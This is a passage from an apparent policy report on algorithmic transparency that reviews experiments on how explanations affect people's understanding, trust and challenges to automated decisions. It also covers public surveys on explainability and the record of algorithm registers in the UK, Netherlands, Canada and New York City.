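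Experiments define success differently. Some measure *comprehension*, meaning whether people can tell what the algorithm does with the facts it receives. Others measure *trust*, meaning how willing people are to rely on the algorithm or on whoever runs it. A third outcome is *error detection*, where people notice that a particular result is wrong. An affected person usually wants a *successful challenge*, where the organisation corrects a wrong decision.

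A person can easily understand a score without noticing an error in it, or notice the error without getting it corrected. The hypothetical defendant whose record contains a clerk's mistake could understand the PSA's points perfectly and never look at the line for pending charges. The defendant could also spot the mistake and fail to persuade the court. Trusting the score would not help the defendant with either problem.

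### Predicting what an algorithm will do

One way to test whether people understand an algorithm is to ask them to predict its results. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this with 199 people in the US from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The study's algorithm sorted applicants for a master's course into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", by adding up weighted points for 15 attributes such as test scores.

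The researchers varied whether the explanation was open or closed, and whether it was interactive or static. Open versions had a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the result, while closed versions gave only the applicant's details and the result. In interactive versions, people could change an applicant's details and see how the result changed. In static versions, they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. A control group got just a list of the attributes. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions hid the attribute's name so that people couldn't rely on obvious guesses, such as that better grades help.

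| Version | Average score out of 12 | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Closed and static | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Open and static | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Closed and interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Open and interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Judging by the sample questions in the paper, someone guessing at random would have scored a little over 4. So the bare list of inputs taught people almost nothing about how the algorithm used them. The closed static version may not have helped either. The paper's text describes it as an improvement, but the gain in the table of results was small enough to be due to chance.

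Letting people experiment with the algorithm led to about two more correct answers, and showing them its workings led to about one more. This is encouraging for web calculators like the one Sarah Meredith used, and for sliders like those in the Kenyan phone study. A lender could offer a calculator without publishing the algorithm's weights, although a patient user could probably work out a simple formula from the results.

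Still, the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, even though the algorithm only added up points. Graduates averaged about one more correct answer than other participants. People who saw the workings understood the algorithm better but didn't feel that they did. An organisation that only asks its customers whether an explanation was clear could therefore choose one that helps them less.

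How much people understand also depends on the kind of explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan decisions, found that people's understanding of the AI's output and of the explanations varied with the type of help they received, but their understanding of the loan details was much the same in every group.

### Reading too much into an explanation

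People can read an explanation correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion from it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an algorithm that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three common kinds of explanation for the same applicant:

- the number of points that each fact had added to the applicant's score or taken away from it
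- the smallest changes that would have earned a better score (a *counterfactual explanation*)
- curves showing how the score would move if one fact changed and the others stayed the same

The nine people interviewed generally understood what each explanation showed, but they made mistakes when asked about something it didn't contain, and rarely said that they couldn't tell. Four thought that the points showed which way to change a fact. Seven thought that the facts in the smallest set of changes must have mattered most to the original score. All nine judged a fact's importance from the shape of its curve.

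The first mistake could cost somebody money. Suppose a lender takes points off applicants who have no credit cards or more than five. An applicant with six cards reads that "number of credit cards" lowered their score by eight points, and opens another to build up a credit history. That lowers the score further, and the explanation gave no warning of this. A US refusal notice can leave the same gap if the lender names a factor without indicating whether the applicant's number was too high or too low.

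Giving people more explanations helped little. When they saw all three side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and either ignore the others or treat them as confirmation. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often failed to correct the misreadings too, because it never explained why people's first conclusion didn't follow.

### Help from a chatbot

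Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that told people when an explanation couldn't answer their question and why, then offered one that could. It used a large language model to compare each question with notes on what each kind of explanation can and can't show.

The researchers tested it online with 316 people. Each person saw either the points or the curves, and had no chatbot, a chatbot that only pointed out the limits, or the full version. They then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about new applicants. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

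| Correct answers | Points for each fact | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Full chatbot | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement for the points came from the "cannot tell" questions. The published averages imply that people without a chatbot got about 37% of these right, while people who had used the full version got about 73% right.

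This is good evidence that a language model can help laypeople read a disclosure, because they had to answer the test questions without it. The measured gain is probably inflated, though. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions, and those with the full version spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without one. The chatbot's notes also covered the common misreadings from the interviews, and the test questions were about much the same things. The algorithm used only six facts, and nobody had to read source code or a long technical document, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would help a layperson understand Ofqual's 319 pages.

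*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) examined who benefits from a chatbot that advises people on how to lower an algorithm's estimate of their risk of heart disease. The chatbot was meant to improve on ordinary counterfactual explanations, which can recommend absurd changes. For example, an algorithm with no medical information might recommend intensive running to an 80-year-old with a heart condition.

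Of the 34 non-experts who tried the chatbot, those with experience of similar tools used it more effectively. The sample was small, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is much less capable than newer models. But the result gives a benefits agency a reason to keep its telephone line rather than replace it with a chatbot, since claimants who have never used a chatbot may need the most help.

### Catching an algorithm's mistakes

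Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that people who can predict an algorithm don't always notice when it goes wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a formula. In the first experiment, everyone who had the formula's help saw the same flats and the same suggested prices. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, and was shown with or without its weights.

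The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. This worked well enough for ordinary flats, but the researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its suggested price, an amount few buyers would pay for them.

As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at predicting what it would suggest. But for the flat with three bathrooms, they corrected the suggested price less than people who didn't see the weights. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average and got the same result.

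In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and those who saw its weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some people also got a warning about the flat's unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when it was given. The weights probably took people's attention away from the flat itself. People may also have anchored on the formula's price, having just worked out what it would be.

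The weights were still useful for finding the fault. The researchers had designed the strange flat by looking at the weights and seeing how much the formula would overvalue bathrooms. Disclosing the weights helped specialists who were looking for a weakness, but hindered laypeople who were trying to price a flat. This fits the audits, and it supports publishing weights for outsiders without showing them to everyone by default.

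These participants were more like a judge or caseworker using a score than like the person being scored. An agency could use both remedies with its staff. A pretrial officer could record a view before seeing the PSA score, and the software could flag unusual cases. Some errors would still get through. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) compared people making decisions alone with people who received suggestions from either a set of rules or a machine-learning system. The suggestions led to more correct decisions overall, and experience combined with explanations helped people reject bad suggestions. But even experienced people missed some mistakes.

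### Accepting or challenging a refusal

The experiment closest to an affected person's situation comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they were applying for credit, and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Each person judged five applications and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals:

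- **Wrong data:** the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- **Too much weight on one fact:** the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their available credit, but the algorithm looked only at their debt-collection record.
- **A missing fact:** the applicant earned £280,000, but the algorithm ignored income.

One group of participants saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants beside each item. A second group saw only the facts the algorithm used, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt. A third saw a combination of the two. The fourth saw that combination and the exact decision rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

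The table compares the first group with the fourth.

| | List of data | Combination with exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the most important fact | 67% | 85% |
| Understood the algorithm's role in the decision | 46% | 34% |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 93% |
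| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 31% |

Almost all participants noticed the wrong data. They could compare the algorithm's data with the correct facts, as an affected person could if the organisation disclosed its inputs. This is encouraging for people who, like the defendant affected by the clerk's mistake, mainly need to see what the organisation has on file about them.

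The exact rule made people worse at catching faults in the algorithm's logic. The third and fourth groups differed only in whether they saw the rule. Seeing it cut the share who challenged the refusal based on one fact by 12 percentage points, and the share who challenged the refusal that ignored income by 5 points. More than 90% of people in every group accepted the correct decisions, so the first group wasn't doing better simply by challenging everything.

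Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. The layout may also have contributed. The first group saw the £280,000 income beside the average for past applicants, where it would have stood out. The algorithm's flaw was that it ignored income, so the tables for the other groups had no income row, and a missing row is easy to overlook.

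This result calls for caution for two reasons. Every group got some explanation, so it doesn't show that people would do better with none. And only the case with wrong data contained an objective error that participants could check. In the other two cases, the researchers labelled the refusals wrong because a fuller look at the applicant pointed to a low risk of missed payments. A participant could reasonably think that a lender may refuse anyone with a debt-collection record, however rich they are. Some participants who accepted that refusal may have understood the rule and had no objection to it.

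Even so, the experiment points to a serious problem with sending the full rule to each affected person. Seeing the rule helped people name the most important fact, and they liked having it, but they became less likely to object when the rule was bad.

### Why trust is a poor measure of disclosure

In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, the people who saw the exact rule were the most likely to say they had enough information, and they were more confident than those who saw only the list. But they made the fewest correct judgements of any group, so the researchers would have chosen the wrong explanation if they had asked people only how they felt.

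In the admissions experiment, participants' understanding rose, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between any of the five groups. Some participants disliked the idea of a machine making the decision, however it worked. One wanted to "interview and sell my case to the admissions officer directly", which no explanation of the algorithm could provide.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec found that more detail can also go along with less trust. The 103 participants were students on an online course who had submitted essays for other students to grade. Software then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or lenient graders. Students also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell who had done worse than they expected. Some got one sentence with their grade, some also got a short account of how and why the software adjusted it, and some got that account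 plus the original grades. The table shows their average trust in the system, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Account of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Account and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Explaining the adjustment closed the gap between disappointed students and the rest, but showing the original grades reopened it. The grades may have drawn students' attention back to a result they disliked, and the extra detail may also have confused them.

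The groups were small, and Kizilcec didn't report a direct test of the drop from 3.72 to 2.77. The trust score also included a question about how well students understood the grading, so it partly measures comprehension. A strength of the experiment is that the grades were real and counted towards a certificate. But even if the drop is genuine, the course shouldn't necessarily hide the original grades, because a student needs them to dispute an adjustment.

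Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compares how access to the algorithm and an explanation of its result affect trust. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had a stronger effect than access, and some of the effect extended to trust in the official making the decision, but the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios. FORRT's catalogue of replication studies lists a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues with a "mixed" outcome. Explanation increased trust again, but this time access mattered as well.

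If the aim is trust, this is a fair reason to prefer individual explanations to replicable disclosure. But most people will never read a published algorithm, so its effect on their trust is a poor measure of its value. Lighthouse Reports couldn't have audited Rotterdam's model from a letter explaining one person's score.

Explanations can also increase trust for reasons largely unrelated to their content. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on algorithms that make recommendations to people using police services. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. Explanations of any form increased trust, and the researchers suggest that people may simply respond to seeing the government make an effort.

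An agency could exploit this by attaching a friendly explanation to a bad algorithm. Good disclosure ought to make people trust a bad algorithm less. A judge who learns that the PSA's violence flag is usually wrong should rely on it less, so it would be a mistake for an experiment to count that loss of trust as a failure of disclosure. A better experiment would give people explanations of both an accurate algorithm and a faulty one, and test whether they could tell which to rely on.

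People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In the first of the New York flat experiments, people who saw the two-fact formula with its weights reported more confidence in their formula than people who saw the eight-fact formula without its weights, but their own estimates followed it no more closely.

### From noticing a mistake to getting it corrected

Participants in the credit experiment only had to choose an option on a screen to challenge a refusal. A real claimant has to find the appeals process, meet its deadline, gather evidence and persuade somebody. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that, besides an explanation, a claimant needs evidence, somewhere to take the complaint, clear standards for judging it, and a remedy if it succeeds.

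Some popular kinds of explanation aren't designed to help people challenge decisions. If a lender writes that an applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, the applicant knows what to aim for next time but can't tell from the letter whether the refusal was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues formally that counterfactual explanations like this one, along with other common methods, are of limited value for contesting decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that although many writers want explanations to make decisions contestable, few have spelled out what that would mean.

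None of the experiments above followed people through an appeal, so they can't show whether any explanation leads to more successful challenges. Most used paid volunteers who had nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. Someone who has lost their benefits would probably read more carefully, and would know their own circumstances far better than a volunteer knows an invented applicant's. But they might also be ill or frightened, have poor English, or be less used to reading instructions on a screen than people who do online studies for a living.

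The chatbot study took about 14 minutes on average, while a claimant might have weeks to think about a letter and could show it to a friend. None of these experiments gave participants a lawyer or welfare adviser. A long technical disclosure that a claimant can't understand might be what an adviser needs, so testing it only on people working alone could make it look less useful than it is.

An agency that already sends out thousands of refusals could test this on real decisions by randomly sending people one of two letters and counting how many refusals it reversed on appeal. If it currently reverses 2% of refusals and a better letter would raise that to 3%, it would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer in total than the Financial Conduct Authority recruited online. An independent reviewer would also have to check a sample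 of the cases, including those where nobody appealed, because more reversals are an improvement only if the original decisions were wrong.

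## Surveys of what people want to be told

An agency choosing what to put in a letter or on a website could ask people what they want to know. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had the research firm BritainThinks do this in April and May 2021. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (BritainThinks, 2021) describes four weeks of online tasks and video discussions with 36 people from across the UK, 32 of whom finished. The firm chose them for variety, so they weren't a representative sample.

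The study took weeks because most participants started with little idea of what an algorithm was. When the researchers asked for examples, some named supermarket self-checkouts. Participants then considered three systems that a public body might use. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average trust was 3.9 for a system that scored job applicants' video interviews, 4.7 for one that decided where to send police officers, and 7.5 for one that checked number plates in a car park.

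Participants wanted public bodies to publish everything about these systems, with some exceptions for policing. They also wanted the information to be short, simple and free of jargon, and they didn't expect to read it unless something went wrong. Partway through, BritainThinks asked what they thought was "most important for algorithmic decision making in the public sector". The percentages in the report work out as follows:

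| Most important | People (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Citizens get simple information about decisions that affect them | 12 |
| Citizens get detailed technical information about decisions that affect them | 10 |
| Citizens get simple information about algorithms in general | 5 |
| Experts, journalists and charities get detailed information | 3 |
| Citizens get detailed technical information about algorithms in general | 2 |

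Only three participants put experts first. But when participants later had to design the notices themselves, some realised how little they would read and decided it mattered more for experts to have the details. Their reasoning matches the standard defence of disclosure, which is that other people can do the reading.

### Two tiers of information

The participants' designs settled the conflict between completeness and simplicity by dividing the information into two tiers. The first tier reaches people before or as they encounter the algorithm. It covers what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and where to ask a question or find out more. The second tier repeats all this and adds the data, privacy, human oversight, risks, who is affected, the companies involved and the technical details. Anyone can look it up on a website, or phone if they aren't online. (The recording standard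 that the UK government published later that year also has two tiers.)

Participants wanted the first tier to reach people in different ways depending on the system. They wanted a sign at the entrance to the car park, and leaflets and radio announcements about the police system. Job applicants would get a notice in the application, then an email explaining how the system had assessed them. Participants also wanted applicants to know the criteria in advance so that they could prepare, though an employer might object for fear that applicants would game the system. Some participants wanted to keep the policing data secret in case criminals used it.

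Before the notices were designed, 33 people ranked nine categories of information, with nine points for first place and one for last. "How does an algorithm work?" averaged 7.21 points and "Why is an algorithm used?" averaged 7.18. Whom to contact came sixth, with 4.42, but it moved to the first tier after people discussed what they would need if something went wrong.

People ranked risks third, but in discussion some worried that mentioning them would cause alarm. One said, "I'd rather not know risks and just go with it." An agency shouldn't be too quick to leave risks out for this reason. The category included possible bias and what the agency would do if it found any, and omitting that information would protect the agency more than the people it makes decisions about.

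Technical details came eighth. BritainThinks had labelled this category "Technicalities" and included accuracy and failure rates in it. Participants had asked, without prompting, for evidence from pilot studies that the algorithms worked, so they seem to have wanted the error rates but been put off by the name.

### Giving up accuracy for an explanation

BritainThinks' participants could ask for everything because they didn't have to give anything up in return. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England had to decide whether AI decisions should come with an explanation "even if that results in less accurate decisions". A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear from expert witnesses over several days and then vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on the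 two juries, which had 18 members in Manchester and 18 in Coventry. Each juror received £500 for five days.

The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert, and people could learn which facts mattered to its decisions but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing. The jurors voted on which system to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and predicting whether an offender would reoffend.

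| | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Votes for B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Votes for C (most accurate) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". But patients who don't get the kidney may have more questions, as Sarah Meredith did about the liver score.

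For recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted any job had one best candidate, and they thought an explanation would help applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried that the data were biased and wanted people to be able to challenge the result.

The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B.

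McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings as ambivalence rather than a clear preference for accuracy. The kidney votes give this some support, since thirteen jurors called an explanation at least fairly important but only three voted for a system that would give one.

### Higher stakes and scarcer resources

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the first, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an AI "is explainable, even if it performs accurately". The median was 5 for an AI that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises photos. When the researchers asked representative samples whether the AI should be "understandable", the average rating across all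 uses was 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK.

The researchers then varied the details of five decisions, such as who gets a vaccine or a standby seat on a flight. People thought explanations were more important when more was at stake and when there wasn't enough for everyone.

In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. So people were most willing to give up explanations in the situations where they cared about them most. These findings are compatible, because someone who badly needs a vaccine has more reason to care about both accuracy and explanations.

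People leaned only modestly towards accuracy. In the larger study, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, according to the published figures, so many people must have preferred explanation. Stakes and scarcity had tiny effects in that study. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have favoured accuracy, because the instructions defined it as making fewer mistakes. The other end of the slider also described the AI as "not at all accurate", which few people would want.

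Stakes alone can't explain the jurors' preferences, because they wanted explanations most in criminal justice, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of their freedom. The Ada Lovelace Institute's evidence review *What do public think about AI* (2023) lists other things that people weigh: whether the decision is mechanical or subjective, whether it is the person's only chance, and whether the information would help them do something useful. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly and can do little with an explanation of the diagnosis, whereas a defendant can use an explanation to dispute a prediction. The jurors didn't consider benefits or credit, but refusals there seem closer to the defendant's case, since the person can correct a record or appeal.

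Both groups of researchers asked people to assume that explainable models are less accurate. Often they aren't, and van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model can sometimes do as well as a complex one. An agency therefore can't use the juries' votes to defend an opaque model unless it has shown that the model is more accurate than one it could explain.

### National surveys in the UK

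When researchers ask about AI decisions in general, far fewer people choose accuracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK adults from October and November 2024. Respondents were first told that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than people, but that it "may not always be possible to explain" their decisions. Asked to choose from several statements about the trade-off, 62% said that an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% said that accuracy was more important.

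Many of these people objected to more than the lack of an explanation. The report says that 37% wanted humans to make the decisions, but *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by NatCen, which carried out the survey, puts the figure at 31%. Having humans decide was the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over. Those aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it makes decisions less accurate.

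The 8% here is far below the 33 of 36 jurors who chose the most accurate system for kidneys. But the jurors had several days to consider a particular decision, while the survey didn't say what the decision was or how much accuracy people would have to give up for an explanation. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of research on public opinion, warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. Different results can therefore be used to argue that the public prefers accuracy or that it prefers explanation.

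The two sources agree more when the survey questions are about a specific use of AI. Given a list of possible concerns, 54% of people picked a lack of transparency for AI that assesses welfare claims. The share was the same for loans, but only 41% for cancer scans. Like the jurors, they seem less worried about unexplained decisions in medicine.

Respondents also said what would make them more comfortable with AI, and could choose as many answers as they liked. The most common answer was laws and regulation (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against decisions (65%). Information on how AI systems had made decisions about them was chosen by 61%.

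In a more recent survey, the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2026) questioned 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It asked how far they agreed that legislation was needed to improve transparency about the development of AI systems. Fifty-five per cent strongly agreed and 23% tended to agree. However, the question was about how companies develop AI, not about what a claimant should learn from a refusal letter. Respondents also favoured legislation in general. At least 70% agreed with each of the ministry's other three suggestions, which were to make AI safer, reduce bias and stop AI replacing jobs.

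### What the builders work on

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put similar questions to the people who make these systems. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 builders, such as engineers and data scientists, and interviewed seven more. Most worked on systems for government, public services, health care or finance. The builders focused much more on making their systems accurate and finding bugs than on helping affected people understand decisions. They had little confidence in the available tools for explaining AI, and the information they gave out differed noticeably from what they thought would be useful.

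Only 19 people finished the survey, so its percentages are rough. But Mozilla had looked for builders who already worked on transparency, and other builders probably give it even less attention. Respondents said their organisations' leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because there was little legal pressure to do so. The survey was done before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so that pressure may have grown since.

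Eight of 25 builders either thought the measure their system optimised didn't match its stated goal or doubted that it was the right measure. An advertising system might, for example, maximise clicks on the assumption that people click on what they find useful. In the first tier of BritainThinks' format, a summary based on the stated goal could therefore be wrong about what the algorithm does and why the organisation uses it, the two things the public most wants to know. The agency would have to ask the builders what the system actually predicts.

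### Wanting information and using it

None of these researchers watched anyone look for information about a real decision. After spending a month on the subject, BritainThinks' participants predicted that they would rarely look for it. People who have never thought about algorithms are unlikely to be more interested. The share who said the information would make them more comfortable, 61%, therefore does not predict how many would open it.

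Low readership wouldn't prove that people didn't mean what they said, though, because people can want information to be available without expecting to use it. One participant said of public information that "it's important to be there if you do need to find it". Suppose a council's algorithm decides 50,000 claims a year and gets 1% of them wrong. If only those 500 claimants looked at the web page, 99% of claimants would not have seen it, but it would still have reached everyone who most needed it. They would have to know the page exists, however, and in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims.

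Preferences are also a poor guide to which details help, as the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment showed. But surveys can measure which treatment people find acceptable, and this matters for the democratic argument. If an agency's power over people depends partly on the limits their community sets, then the agency has grounds to give reasons for decisions about people's lives when a large majority want them, even if few people read them closely. This holds only if there is still a majority when the question changes, and for medical decisions there isn't.

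Most people in a national survey have probably never had an algorithm turn them down for anything important. BritainThinks made some effort to address this, recruiting four people who had recently done a video job interview and four who had dealt with the police or courts. People an agency had refused in the past month would be a better guide to what its refusal letter should contain.

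## How registers and notice duties work in practice

Some governments already require organisations to disclose the algorithms they use. Researchers and auditors have counted how many organisations complied, read what those organisations published, and occasionally checked whether anyone else read it. The newest laws have no track record yet. In the UK, for example, people have had a right to information about significant, solely automated decisions only since February 2026 (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

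A disclosure duty can fail because organisations publish nothing, because they publish too little for an outsider to check the algorithm, or because nobody uses what they publish. Each failure needs its own remedy. A fine might make an organisation publish a missing record but won't make the record informative, and even a detailed record doesn't help a claimant who has never heard of it.

### Asking agencies for their records

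Before most registers existed, the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested what US public bodies would disclose. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they sent 42 open-records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, including the PSA. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the rule, with its factors and weights, and a good account of how the developers arrived at it. The county uses its algorithm to screen calls about suspected child abuse and neglect.

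Trade secrecy was one obstacle, since some vendors had made agencies promise confidentiality. But often the agency didn't have the documents, either because nobody had written them or because the vendor had kept them and the agency had never insisted on getting them. An open-records law can't help with this, because it only covers records an agency holds.

A duty to publish could do better if it required agencies to collect the information before using an algorithm. It could also help people who don't know what to ask for. Brauneis and Goodman knew which six programs interested them, but a benefits claimant may not know that the agency uses an algorithm.

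### How complete the registers are

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a public body's algorithms, in November 2021. It was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it compulsory for central government. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. This can include a tool that only ranks cases for staff. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies to take part.

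The mandate had little effect at first. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, which implies there were about six in May 2024. LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’* reports that the Public Accounts Committee found 33 in January 2025. The committee (2025) complained that progress was slow and that too few departments were taking part. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreeing something in a meeting doesn't mean teams will file their records straight away.

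Campaigners found far more algorithms than the government had registered. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) listed 41 tools in February 2023 and 55 that October. For at least six months after that, the official register had no more than about six. The two lists use different definitions, so six out of 55 isn't a compliance rate. But the legal charity's list was clearly a better source than the government's own website, even though the charity had no power to compel anyone to disclose their tools.

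The official register had grown to 125 records by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on an OECD website. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* contains 136 records from 73 public bodies. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year.

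This achievement is limited, partly because departments identify their own tools, so one that a department overlooked or judged out of scope doesn't count as missing. Tools adopted after March 2025 don't count either. The target also left out arm's-length bodies, which include the prison and probation service. Nobody has published a count of the tools in use, so the share covered by the 136 records is unknown.

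The total also includes algorithms that few people would think make decisions about them. The Met Office, for example, has a record for the supercomputer that produces its weather forecasts. Other algorithms matter more to individuals, such as the tool that gives households a rebate on their energy bills without them having to apply.

For the Netherlands, there is at least one estimate of what was missing. The government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022, and by 2025 it had around 1,000 entries, which looks impressive beside the British total. But in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register. Many of the 433 were experiments or internal tools, so leaving them out may not have hidden much from the public. Still, the 1,000 entries alone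 would have given no hint of the gap. (Many came from municipalities, and an algorithm doesn't have to be AI to be on the register.)

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment for systems that make or support certain decisions about people. In November 2025 the government also opened a register of more than 400 AI systems, most of them for internal use. Departments have published only a few dozen impact assessments. A tool that summarises meetings, for example, doesn't need one, so the gap between the two numbers isn't evidence of widespread law-breaking.

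New York City has tried to list its own algorithms through annual reports. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, followed up on a critical 2023 audit and found that the city still had no complete inventory. The city relies on its agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson replied that the latest annual report, in March 2026, had documented a record number. The city council had also ordered a new office to examine these tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

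All of these governments are ahead of most others. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. Even where disclosure is required, it may not happen. Across all the areas of AI policy in the index, the researchers found evidence that governments were carrying out their policies in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South.

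### What the published records leave out

A UK record has two tiers. The first gives the tool's name, a short description and a contact address. In the second, the department explains who is responsible for the tool, why it uses it, how staff review the results, how people can appeal, what model and data are involved, and what could go wrong.

Departments can leave out a lot of this. If officials fear that disclosure would let people game the tool, create a security risk or expose a supplier's secrets, the exemptions policy generally advises them to give less detail. They might describe the type of data without naming the sources, or summarise broadly how the tool works. Under the policy, departments should not stretch the commercial exemption, and they should make suppliers aware of the standard when they invite bids. That would help with the problem Brauneis and Goodman found. But a department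 can comply fully without giving anyone enough information to reproduce any of a tool's results.

A short record can still be useful, since it could easily include one plain, important fact, such as the five-year limit in the UK's liver score. But it doesn't contain enough for the kind of test that Lighthouse Reports ran on Rotterdam's model. People who want to run such a test still have to ask for the model, though they now know from the record that it exists and whom to contact.

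A disclosure duty can produce little useful information when it isn't tied to particular tools, as Australia's experience shows. Since February 2025, many federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many agencies' statements were hard to find or not very informative. An agency could describe its general principles without telling a claimant which of its decisions involve an algorithm.

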